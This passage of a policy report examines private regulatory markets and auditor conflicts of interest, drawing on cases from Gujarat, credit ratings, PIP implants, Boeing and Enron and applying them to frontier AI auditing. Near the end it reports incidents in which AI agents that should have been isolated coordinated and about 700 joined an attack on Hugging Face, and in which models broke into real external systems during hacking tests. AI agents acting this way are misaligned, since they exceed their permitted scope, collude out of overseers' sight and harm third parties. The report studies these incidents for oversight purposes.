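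Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more pollution at the plants with the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39 percent of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the repeat readings.

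About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the new rules than at those under the old ones. The difference was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be due to chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1 percent of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations.

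Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, and that rise could be due to chance. Duflo and colleagues explain that honest reports made a difference where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in fewer than 10 percent of cases just above a limit, but in more than 70 percent of cases above ten times the limit.

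The researchers introduced the changes together, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, since an auditor could have taken the money and kept inventing numbers. The experiment also lasted only two years, and the colleges might eventually have colluded with the auditors they were checking. The researchers put the cost at about $1,300 per plant and the benefits at about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive.

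Better auditors did not stop plants from avoiding the audit. Each year, roughly three in ten plants filed no report, whether they were under the old rules or the new ones.

### What makes inspectors stricter

Inspectors may miss or overlook problems even when they don't invent results. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries. One large auditing company carried them out between 2004 and 2009 for brands that wanted to know about conditions at their suppliers. Its inspectors looked for violations such as child labour, blocked fire exits and pay below the minimum wage, and reported an average of 6.5 per audit.

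The researchers compared different audits of the same factory, allowing for other differences between them.

| Feature of the audit | Violations reported |
|---|---|
| The factory or its agent paid, not the brand | 8 percent fewer |
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4 percent fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | 0.14 more per audit |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6 percent more |
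| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7 percent more |

More experienced teams also reported more violations, although each extra year of experience added fewer. Neither graduate degrees nor unannounced visits made a clear difference.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody repeated the audits to check the true number of violations. A team that reports more may be better at finding problems, or just stricter. Even so, the effect of payment looks much smaller than in Gujarat, possibly because the brands nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay, so a factory had little chance to shop for a lenient inspector.

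Short and colleagues cite research in which private inspectors were more lenient when they faced more competition or hoped to sell the client other services. They also describe a factory in Pakistan that auditors certified in 2012 as meeting a respected standard for working conditions. A few weeks later, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped behind locked exits and barred windows.

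### Credit ratings before 2008

A credit rating agency estimates how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally bought these ratings, but in the early 1970s the agencies began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Governments also wrote ratings into their rules, for example to decide how much capital a bank had to hold against a bond. A high rating therefore became valuable even if investors didn't believe it, much as a certificate from a private regulator would be to Tarn.

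By the 2000s banks were bundling thousands of home loans into securities and asking credit rating agencies to rate them. A bank could show a deal to several agencies and hire the one that offered the best rating. In 2006 one agency, Moody's, gave its top rating to 30 mortgage securities every working day, according to the 2011 report of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crash. Moody's later downgraded 83 percent of those securities.

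The agencies would have made some of these mistakes whoever paid them, because their models greatly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall across the whole country at once. But there is also evidence that money influenced the ratings. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency, which found that the team that monitored securities after their sale made more accurate judgements than the team that handled new business. Another study compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

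The rating agencies had little to fear from being wrong. Hadfield and Clark point out that lawmakers had deliberately shielded them from liability for rating errors. Issuers and agencies also earned their fees immediately, while investors might not discover a bad rating for years.

In 2008 New York's attorney general persuaded the credit rating agencies to charge for reviewing mortgage securities even if the bank then hired a competitor, so that an agency would no longer lose its whole fee by giving an unwelcome opinion. In 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act created an SEC office to inspect the agencies every year. The Senate had voted for a board that would assign an agency to each complex security, similar to the Gujarat reform, but Congress replaced it with a requirement to study the idea. Issuers still generally choose and pay the agencies.

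### The PIP breast implants

The European Union lets private companies called notified bodies check medical devices before sale. Each manufacturer chooses and pays its own notified body, and national authorities decide which companies may do the work. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's design file and quality-control system.

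PIP then filled most of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV Rheinland visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with advance notice, and employees hid the evidence before each visit. TÜV Rheinland never tested an implant or examined the company's purchase records, which could have shown that PIP was buying far too little of the approved gel.

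French government inspectors found the unapproved silicone in 2010, after surgeons reported unusual numbers of ruptured implants. By then more than 300,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants. The company's founder went to prison for fraud.

The certifier's own responsibility was harder to settle. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records only if they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. A certifier could therefore follow the rules while doing little to discover fraud. Some French courts nevertheless found TÜV Rheinland negligent and ordered it to compensate victims.

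The EU has since made the rules much stricter. Notified bodies must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples of higher-risk devices. Experts from other countries help to assess the notified bodies. But too few notified bodies were approved under the new rules to handle all the devices that needed new certificates, so in 2023 the EU extended its deadlines by several years. A government that suddenly raised its standards for AI testers could face a similar shortage.

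### Boeing's checks on its own aircraft

The US aviation authority, the FAA, has never had enough engineers to check every part of every new aircraft, so for decades it has delegated some of the work to people in the industry. It once appointed these people individually, but from 2009 it let Boeing run a unit that approved much of the company's work on the FAA's behalf. Boeing selected and paid the unit's roughly 1,500 employees, and about 45 FAA staff supervised them.

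Boeing designed the 737 MAX with software that could push the plane's nose down if a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, so a single fault could activate it. Boeing made the software more powerful during development, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it. The software contributed to crashes in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, which killed 346 people.

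A congressional investigation later published a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees who did the FAA's work. Of those who replied, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure. They were in a more difficult position than the auditors in Gujarat because they could lose their careers, not just a client.

In 2020 Congress made the FAA approve each member of the manufacturers' units that certify aircraft on its behalf, and made it illegal for managers to interfere with their work. Congress also restricted the delegation of approval for new safety-critical features until the FAA had reviewed the assumptions behind them. The FAA had already taken back the final check of each new 737 MAX. Even so, in January 2024 a panel blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because four bolts were missing, and the FAA itself had issued the plane's airworthiness certificate.

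Delegation also coincided with a long period, from February 2009 to January 2025, when no US airline had a major fatal crash. Private checking was only one of many reasons, but the record makes it hard to argue that delegation is always reckless. People in aviation also learn quickly from failures, because everyone knows when an airliner crashes and independent investigators publish the causes.

### Auditors before and after Enron

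Listed companies must hire an outside firm to audit their accounts. Enron hired Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, and in 2000 paid it $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen would have risked losing both sources of income if it had refused to approve the accounts.

Until 2002, the accounting profession mostly supervised itself. The big firms reviewed one another's work every three years, and around the time Enron went bankrupt, Deloitte gave Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable review. Andersen had a valuable reputation to protect and still approved misleading accounts. After prosecutors charged it with destroying documents, its clients left and the firm collapsed.

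Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, independent directors now hire the auditor, a job that managers had often done before, and the auditor can't sell the same client most kinds of consulting. The partner in charge of an audit must hand it over after five years. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms and can fine them or bar them from the work. It inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least once every three years. The SEC appoints the board's members, and its funding comes mainly from a compulsory fee on listed companies.

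Companies still pay the firms that audit them. Three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make companies change audit firms regularly, according to Duflo and colleagues, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

Some evidence suggests that the inspections help. Several countries, including China, refused for years to let the board inspect audit firms on their territory. In a 2016 study of foreign companies listed in the United States, the accounting scholar Phillip Lamoreaux found that auditors the board could inspect were more likely than those it could not to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls.

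In 2024 the board's inspectors still found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinion in 39 percent of the audits reviewed, down from 46 percent the year before. The board chooses some audits for review because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, and a poor audit doesn't necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong.

The inspections can also be corrupted. In 2018 prosecutors charged former employees of the board and of KPMG, another big accounting firm, over a scheme to leak the list of KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG staff had gone back over some of those audits to improve the paperwork. A licensed AI tester would have similar reasons to find out which of its tests the government planned to repeat.

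### Lawyers in England and Wales

Legal services in England and Wales are probably the closest existing parallel to a regulatory market. Until the Legal Services Act of 2007, professional bodies such as the Law Society both represented lawyers and disciplined them. The Act required them to separate these roles and put a public body, the Legal Services Board, in charge of several approved regulators.

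The largest of these is the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA). Others cover barristers, patent lawyers and licensed conveyancers, who handle property sales. Lawyers fund their regulators through annual fees, and the regulators fund the board. The board publishes assessments of each regulator. It can also set a regulator targets, order it to improve, fine it or recommend that the government cancel its approval.

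The regulators compete a little. A firm that handles property sales can often choose between the SRA and the conveyancers' regulator, and since 2014 an accountants' body has been able to license firms to deal with the estates of people who have died. But most solicitors have no practical alternative to the SRA. The Act has done more to open the market to new kinds of legal business than to make regulators compete.

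The supervision has had serious failures. In 2023 the SRA closed Axiom Ince, a law firm that was missing more than £60 million of its clients' money. A review for the Legal Services Board concluded the next year that the SRA had not acted adequately or efficiently, and the board ordered it to improve. Then another legal business, the PM Law Group, collapsed, and a review found that the SRA had the information and opportunities it needed to act long before, as Rose reports in *SRA review lays bare missed opportunities to act earlier on PM Law* (2026).

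In September 2026 the Legal Services Board decided to press the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) harder for reform, according to Rose's *Oversight regulator steps up pressure on SRA in wake of PM Law* (2026). By November the SRA was proposing, in its strategy for 2027 to 2030, to supervise risks across whole firms and the market as well as individual lawyers (Rose, *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"*, 2026). It is too early to know whether the plan will work.

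The board's strongest threat, cancelling the SRA's approval, is hardly credible because about 9,000 firms would then need a new regulator, and none of the others could take them all. The conveyancers' regulator is much easier to replace. Hadfield and Clark suggest limiting a private regulator's market share to prevent it from becoming too hard to replace, though the limit would have to apply from the start.

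### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who chose the certifier? | Who paid? | Who checked the certifier? | How did failure show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old rules | The plant | The plant | The state regulator, barely | Only if someone measured again |
| Gujarat, new rules | Researchers, at random | A common pool | Engineering colleges, on a fifth of readings | In repeat readings within weeks |
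| Credit ratings before 2008 | The issuer | The issuer | Almost nobody | In defaults, often years later |
| PIP implants | The manufacturer | The manufacturer | National authorities | In ruptures, years later |
| Boeing | Boeing | Boeing | The FAA, with few staff | In crashes |
| Auditing before 2002 | Usually the company's managers | The company | Other audit firms | When a company collapsed |
| Auditing since 2002 | Independent directors | The company | A public board | In inspections and collapses |
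| Legal services | The law firm, with little choice | Lawyers, through fees | The Legal Services Board | Often after money went missing |

Four of these cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often private certifiers fail. Notified bodies have approved thousands of devices that caused no scandal. The cases also don't show that governments would have done better by themselves. SEC staff had stopped reviewing Enron's annual reports, and FDA inspectors rarely visited many foreign device factories.

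Private certification worked most clearly in Gujarat under the new rules, followed by auditing since 2002, though the evidence there is more mixed. In both cases, someone independent of the client examined samples of the certifier's actual work, and the certifier stood to lose a bonus, future work or the right to audit. By contrast, TÜV Rheinland's supervisors could have read its reports on PIP for years without learning anything about the silicone.

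It is less clear how much it matters who pays. In Gujarat, plants no longer chose or paid their auditors, and no other case went that far. Auditing seems to have improved even though clients still pay, but 39 percent of the inspected audits were still deficient. Better checking therefore seems to help despite the conflict of interest, but probably doesn't fully offset it.

Gujarat also had a regulator that used its powers. In the year before the experiment, officials cut off electricity or water to about one in ten of the plants at least once. If officials had ignored the honest reports as they had ignored the false ones, the plants would have had little reason to clean up.

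### How much of this applies to AI?

The regulatory market has the same basic conflict of interest as Gujarat's old system. Hadfield and Clark, like Ball, would control that conflict partly by threatening to revoke licences. Gujarat's regulator could also strike off dishonest auditors, but that power did very little until someone began to repeat the auditors' measurements.

AI tests would be easier to repeat than pollution audits in one respect. A plant's pollution changes from day to day, so an auditor can blame a different reading on a different batch of dye. If Tarn kept an exact copy of the model its private regulator tested, government staff could run the same questions on it months later.

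Repeat tests would catch a tester that had invented its results, but a careless tester would be harder to identify. Gujarat's auditors measured known pollutants in a standard way, whereas a red team has to search for attacks that perhaps nobody has thought of. If a second team broke Tarn 3's safeguards after the first had failed, the first might have been careless, or the second might have been lucky or have used a newly discovered method.

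Random checks are also weaker when there are few developers, as in frontier AI. In Gujarat, the colleges had about a 96 percent chance of repeating at least one reading by an audit team with 15 plants in a single round of visits. If a private regulator had three developers as clients and filed one report on each, checking a fifth of all reports would give it only a 49 percent chance of facing any check. Officials would do better to repeat part of every report, which is practical with only about fifteen developers.

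Random assignment would also be harder. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms that could all do roughly the same job, but there may be only a few teams able to test a frontier model for biological risks, and each would need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year in industries where getting to know a client is expensive. But long assignments may lead auditors to report fewer problems, as the supply-chain audits suggest inspectors do when they return to the same client.

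## Would competition between private regulators weaken or strengthen oversight?

A regulatory market could have Gujarat's old problem, even without corruption or invented numbers, if companies choose a regulator the way they choose any other supplier. Suppose two private regulators hold licences to test Tarn 3. One usually makes developers spend three months repairing their safeguards before a release, and the other usually finishes in a week. Tarn will want to hire the second. The first will lose clients until it relaxes its tests or closes, and the second will soon have to worry about a competitor that takes three days.

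### What the licence would have to do

Hadfield and Clark reply that the licence would set the outcome private regulators must achieve, so they would compete only on cost and efficiency. If the one-week regulator let dangerous models through, it would lose its licence, and Tarn would have to start again with another regulator.

Competition between private regulators works only if officials can measure the outcome and trace a bad result to the regulator responsible. Officials also have to act before a lenient regulator profits from its leniency, and regulators have to believe that they will. Self-driving cars come close to meeting these conditions, since crashes are common enough to count and officials would know which regulator supervised each car. Tests for biological weapons risk do not meet them, because officials would have to judge the quality of the tests rather than a measured outcome,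 and a lenient regulator could always describe its tests as efficient.

Even a well-enforced licence sets only a minimum. A private regulator that spent more to exceed it would lose clients, so results would tend to stay close to the minimum. The government could raise the minimum as methods improved, but most private regulators would have no reason to tell officials that a higher standard had become affordable. One with a better method might do so, hoping that a higher minimum would shut out its competitors.

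Governments might also compete to attract developers by lowering their minimum standards. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), a game-theory paper, notes that developers may move to places with more favourable rules, though its model does not include such moves.

Competition could raise quality where a developer's customers want strict testing. A hospital buying a diagnostic system wants one that works, so the developer might pay more for a regulator that hospitals trust. But the people a pathogen might kill aren't choosing between Tarn and its competitors, so they can't create the same demand for strict testing.

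Hadfield and Clark also expect private regulators to watch one another and expose any that cheat. A regulator that had just lost Tarn to a lenient competitor would have a motive to do so, but it might have little proof because Tarn's test results would probably be confidential.

### A model of lazy regulators

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses game theory to study the danger that private regulators won't try very hard to catch unsafe companies. Its model has 50 AI companies and 50 regulators. Each regulator first decides whether to be careful or lax. In the main example, a careful regulator spends 1 unit of profit on better tools and staff and catches an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a lax one spends nothing and catches none.

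In the model, companies see which kind of regulator they have, then race in pairs to bring a new kind of AI to market. A company that skips safety work moves 1.5 times as fast but runs a 60 percent risk of a disaster that wipes out its winnings. If a regulator catches it, the company must slow to half the speed of a safe one. Each company either always does safety work, never does it, or does it only when its regulator is careful. Over time, companies and regulators tend to copy whichever strategies earn more.

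With these payoffs, and not counting any harm to outsiders, society is better off with safe companies once the risk of disaster exceeds about 33 percent. Without regulation, companies choose safety only when the risk exceeds about 78 percent. A good regulator can therefore do the most good when the risk is between those two figures.

The government can pay regulators in two ways. Under a bounty, a regulator receives 1.2 units for catching unsafe behaviour. Under what Bova and colleagues call "vigilant incentives", it receives 1.2 units unless it has missed an unsafe company. Their formulas give regulators these profits:

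| Companies' behaviour | Bounty: careful | Bounty: lax | Vigilant: careful | Vigilant: lax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a careful regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row shows why a bounty fails. When a regulator becomes careful, its companies become safe, so it has no violations to catch and earns no bounties. It then cuts its spending, and the companies go back to skipping safety work. The bounty of 1.2 units was too small to cover the cost of care, but a larger one wouldn't solve the problem. At 3 units, a careful regulator would profit 0.8 units while companies were unsafe, then lose 1 unit as soon as they reformed. Bounties might also tempt regulators to exaggerate or invent violations.

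Vigilant incentives pay the regulator for deterring unsafe behaviour as well as for catching it. In the bottom row, a careful regulator now makes 0.2 and a lax one makes nothing. In the model, many regulators, but not all, become careful where it matters most. If companies would be safe anyway, a lax regulator earns one unit more than a careful one. Regulators then gradually stop checking, and unsafe companies can return.

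Bova and colleagues also compared the market with a government agency that was always careful and had the same 60 percent detection rate. The agency deterred more unsafe behaviour, but it also slowed companies down when speed would have been better for society. The market slowed them less in those cases because private regulators stopped checking when it wasn't profitable.

That advantage depends heavily on who suffers in a disaster. In the basic model, only the company that causes the disaster loses anything. Bova and colleagues say that overregulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough. The agency would then lose its main disadvantage. For a risk such as an engineered pandemic, the model seems to favour direct regulation, provided that officials can test as well as private firms can, which Hadfield and Clark doubt.

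Two other assumptions matter more for the argument about leniency. The model matches companies with regulators, so a company can't choose a lenient one, and Bova and colleagues say they did not model capture. The model also assumes the government discovers every unsafe company a regulator missed. If the government discovered only one miss in five, the payment would have to exceed 5 units, instead of 1, for a careful regulator to earn more than a lax one. The model is therefore useful evidence about how to pay regulators, but not evidence that competition for clients is harmless.

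### How few clients change the bargain

A licence works rather like a vigilant incentive, because a private regulator keeps earning fees until officials find that it has failed.

Suppose a private regulator called Plover makes $4 million a year from each client and expects to keep each one for five years. Each client is then worth $20 million to it. One client, Tarn, threatens to move to a competing regulator unless Plover skips an awkward test. If Plover refuses, it loses the $20 million. If it agrees, it keeps Tarn but may lose its licence, and all its clients with it.

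With three clients, Plover's licence is worth $60 million, so Plover profits from agreeing unless its chance of losing the licence is above one in three. With 100 clients, the licence is worth $2 billion, and a chance above one in a hundred is enough to deter Plover.

Officials won't catch every skipped test, and they won't revoke a licence for every one they catch. Suppose repeating Plover's work exposes a skipped test half the time, and officials revoke the licence in half of those cases. Plover then has a one in four chance of losing its licence each time its work is checked.

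| Plover's clients | Chance of losing the licence needed to deter it | Share of reports officials must check |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Above 1% | Above 4% |
| 20 | Above 5% | Above 20% |
| 3 | Above 33% | Checking all of them gives only 25% |

If Plover had only three clients, as it might at the frontier, it would still profit from giving in to Tarn even if officials rechecked every one of its reports. The example assumes only that Tarn could find a single regulator more lenient than Plover. Bova and colleagues suggest that a market with many regulators would be harder to capture, since a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of them, but Tarn would need to collude only with the one it hired.

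Other professions limit the share of an auditor's annual fees that may come from one client, typically to 10 or 15 percent, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). To keep every client below 15 percent, a regulator would need at least seven clients paying equal fees, so fifteen developers could support only two such regulators. Brundage and colleagues suggest that frontier AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could take on other work. Either would help more firms survive, but a higher limit would leave each firm more dependent on its biggest client.

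### Who would do the testing?

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised non-profits and government institutes employ only a few hundred people full-time to assess the safety of frontier AI. METR had roughly 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research about 15 to 20. Many people with the right skills have worked for a developer or would like to. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, used to work at OpenAI. So did Paul Christiano, who founded the organisation METR split off from and later moved to the US government's AI safety institute.

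Someone who has built these systems may know where to look for faults. But a tester who hopes to join Tarn next year has a reason not to embarrass it, and one who has just left may own Tarn shares. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods in both directions, and would bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit. But former employees of private companies may struggle to sell their shares quickly, and a long waiting period could exclude too many of the few qualified people. As a compromise, they propose letting recent employees do narrow technical jobs under someone else's direction. According to CIO Dive, California's AB 1405 includes independence standards for the auditors on its registry.

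Many contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for organisations that assess AI or want to, so they have an interest in the growth of auditing. The paper nevertheless acknowledges that testers may be discouraged from reporting unwelcome findings, because developers now take part voluntarily and can refuse them access to the next model.

An investigation by METR in the summer of 2026 shows how that pressure works when no one pays a fee. In July, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged messages during a hacking test. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, then spent six days at OpenAI's offices studying what the agents had done.

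According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 of free credits to run AI models during the inquiry. Stan adds in *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) that the analysis used a model from the same family as the attackers. OpenAI set the dates the inquiry covered, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems was outside the scope. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, although METR could describe the general terms of the arrangement. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version.

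The credits couldn't be used to pay salaries, and they probably had less influence than METR's hope of being invited back. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that it depends on good relations with developers. It did not want to discourage them from bringing in outsiders after future incidents, and this affected how it drafted and redacted the report. METR stands by its conclusions and says that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice to fill gaps they had identified and gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

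The published findings were unflattering to OpenAI, so the inquiry does not look like a whitewash. But METR had to weigh candour against future access even though it charged nothing. Changing how testers are paid would not remove that conflict, though a legal right to inspect the models might.

### Comparing the remedies

The invented example of Plover, with its three clients, helps to separate remedies that people often propose together.

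| Remedy | What changes for Plover | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Officials assign Tarn's regulator | Tarn can't leave, so giving in earns nothing | Plover may be lazy or expensive |
| A common fund pays, but Tarn still chooses | Almost nothing: $20 million still depends on Tarn | The original conflict |
| Tarn must change regulators within two years | Losing Tarn costs $8 million, so checking just over half of reports deters Plover | Other developers may avoid a strict regulator |
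| A better repeat test exposes 80 percent of failures | Checking just over 83 percent of reports deters Plover | Officials need a test that good |
| Plover pays a fine for every failure exposed | If officials check every report, a fine above $10 million deters it | Fines may discourage firms from entering |

Assignment is the most direct remedy, but it removes the choice that makes this a market. Plover would no longer have to offer a lower price or a faster test to win Tarn's business. Officials could instead let Tarn choose the private regulator that writes its requirements and assign a different firm to repeat some of the tests. Regulators would still compete on method and price, and Tarn would have no power over the firm checking the results. This would require a second team of experts, who are hard to find in this field.

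Pooled funding makes most sense for that second team. If fifteen developers each paid 1 percent of $500 million in revenue, the fund would receive $75 million a year, roughly the scale of the £66 million annual budget that Brundage and colleagues give for the UK's AI Security Institute. They also consider payment by insurers or by large business customers. An insurer has good reason to hire a strict tester because it wants an accurate estimate of what it may have to pay. It has less reason to care about losses beyond the policy's limit, and the losses from an engineered pandemic would exceed any normal limit. Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular model because the evidence is thin, but they wanted progress towards an alternative by the end of 2026.

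Rotation looks weaker in practice than in the table. Gujarat's old rules limited auditors to three years with a client, and their reports were still unreliable. An auditor that has to leave Tarn still needs other developers to hire it, so it may not want a reputation for being difficult.

Liability would make Plover pay damages for its mistakes as well as losing business. But a small testing firm could never fully compensate the victims of a catastrophe, and the threat of a ruinous lawsuit might keep careful firms out of the market. Brundage and colleagues propose protecting auditors who follow established good practice, without leaving a gap in liability. Firms could plan more easily for a regular fine for proven carelessness. Requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings is cheaper still, and Brundage and colleagues cite evidence that this has improved results in financial auditing.

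None of these remedies would help much if Tarn could refuse to show Plover an embarrassing document. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms on access, so that developers can't shop for an auditor who will accept less access. If a company withheld something without good reason, the auditor would have to count that against the company. Guaranteed access and an independently assigned repeat test would do the most to reduce Tarn's power over its regulator.

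### Who decides what counts as safe?

Even strict and honest private regulators could make decisions that belong to the public. Hadfield and Clark criticise industry standards for settling political questions, but their own proposal is open to the same criticism. If a licence requires a "reasonably low" accident rate or forbids an "unjustifiable" effect on protected groups, someone has to decide what those words mean in a test.

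Suppose the government requires software used in hiring to be fair, and licenses two private regulators. One checks that the software selects men and women at the same rate. The other checks that it makes mistakes about men and women equally often. Software can pass one test and fail the other. An employer would hire the regulator whose test its software passes, and so would choose which definition of fairness its software has to meet. This can happen without either regulator being lenient, and both may have satisfied their licences.

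Hadfield and Clark reply that government would set the outcomes through public procedures and could withdraw a licence if it disliked a regulator's interpretation. They point out that managers and directors at AI companies now make many of these choices with no such supervision. Unelected officials at ordinary agencies also interpret vague laws.

But those officials usually have to explain their rules, and people can often challenge the rules in court. A private regulator might treat its test as a trade secret. It would answer to developers as well as to the government, as Hadfield and Clark intend, because it would need the developers' business.

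A numerical target would answer much of this objection and of the objection about leniency. If the law required that no more than 2 percent of attacks on a drone succeed, a private regulator would have little room to choose its own values or quietly favour a client. It could do both if the law instead used a word such as "fair". The government could require private regulators to publish how they interpret such words and to get approval for any choice that mainly concerns values. This would make the market slower to adapt, but only on questions of values, where speed matters least.

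## Can AI auditors yet measure what they would have to certify?

In a regulatory market, officials who can't tell whether Tarn 3 is safe can't tell whether the firm that certified it did a good job, so they have no sound basis for renewing or revoking the firm's licence. How serious this is depends largely on how often the harm happens.

### Counting frauds and counting catastrophes

Suppose two private regulators supervise AI systems that screen card payments. Officials check a million payments under each and find that systems under the first regulator missed 1,000 frauds, while those under the second missed 1,300. Chance alone would almost never produce a gap that large. Officials would still have to check whether the second regulator's clients had faced more criminals, but they could have a fair answer within months.

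Catastrophes are too rare to compare in this way. If each trial carries a risk p of disaster, the chance of n trials in a row without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest risk that a clean record leaves plausible:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

In other words, n trials without a disaster show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk is below about 3/n.

Suppose fifteen developers each run one frontier model for ten years without a catastrophe. That record covers 150 model-years, but the yearly risk for each model could still be as high as 3/150, or 2 percent. At that rate, fifteen models would cause a catastrophe about once every three years. To show that the yearly risk for each model was below 0.1 percent, the same fifteen developers would need 200 years without a catastrophe.

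Comparing private regulators is harder still. Suppose each client's models have a 0.1 percent yearly risk of causing a catastrophe under a careful regulator and a 1 percent risk under a careless one. If each regulator has three clients, the careful one has a 97 percent chance of going ten years without a catastrophe, and the careless one has a 74 percent chance. Most likely both would have spotless records, and officials would renew both licences.

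The calculation also assumes that models in year ten are like those in year one, which is plainly false, and that somebody notices every event. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the second assumption. In July 2026 the company disclosed three cases in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that the search should have covered. Staff found the missed transcripts in August while assembling records to share with METR, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. If a search catches only half of all events, the upper limit on the risk doubles to 6/n.

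Officials could count near misses like these instead of catastrophes, which are less common. But nobody knows how many break-ins during tests correspond to one real disaster, and a private regulator judged on its clients' near misses would have a reason to search for them less thoroughly.

Tests can supply many more trials than history does. Suppose Tarn repairs the safeguards that failed in 3 of 200 attempts, and testers then fail to break them in 300 new attempts. The chance of success could still be as high as 1 percent per attempt, which would give someone who tried 100 times a 63 percent chance of getting through at least once. Automated testing could raise the number of attempts to 30,000 and, if they all failed, lower that 1 percent limit to 0.01 percent. But that figure would apply only to attackers who used the testers' methods, and a serious attacker would look for others.

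Officials might do better to test the private regulators themselves. They could plant 40 known flaws in a practice model and count how many each firm found. A firm that found 36 would almost certainly be better at the job than one that found 24, and officials would know this in weeks. The test would measure skill at finding the kinds of flaws people had already thought of, so it could only partly replace measuring the outcome.

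### Three things an auditor might attest

An "audited" or "verified" developer could have passed any of three quite different checks.

| What the auditor attests | What the auditor needs | Can auditors do it now? | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarn followed its own safety plan | Records, logs and interviews | Mostly, if Tarn gives them access | The plan may be weak or vague |
| Tarn's controls meet a standard | An agreed standard and tests of the controls | Partly, especially for computer security | Good procedures may not stop a new danger |
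| Tarn 3 is safe enough | An estimate of the remaining risk and a limit on it | Not for rare catastrophes | The estimate itself |

Checking whether Tarn followed its plan is ordinary audit work. If the plan promises a hacking test before every release, an auditor can ask for the results, compare the dates and interview the people who ran it. But if the plan promises only "appropriate testing", the auditor has to decide what that means, and people can easily disagree about such wording, as OpenAI's dispute with the Midas Project shows. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published plans but doesn't require an audit. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that, without outside verification, the state may enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases.

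Even this check requires more than reading what the company has written. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR examined part of Anthropic's August 2026 account of the risks from its models. They worked only from the company's internal report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Reviewers who see only a report can find flaws in its argument, but they can't discover that a set of transcripts is missing. Anthropic found its missing transcripts because it had to gather raw records for an outsider.

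Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor must take on trust. They regard METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report, on the risk of sabotage by its models, as one of the first audits at the lowest level, which was the highest anyone had reached by the end of 2025. At the second level, which they want the leading developers to reach soon, auditors would see more confidential material and examine the whole company. The upper two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. So for now, an auditor who reports that Tarn followed its plan is assuming that Tarn didn't try to deceive anyone.

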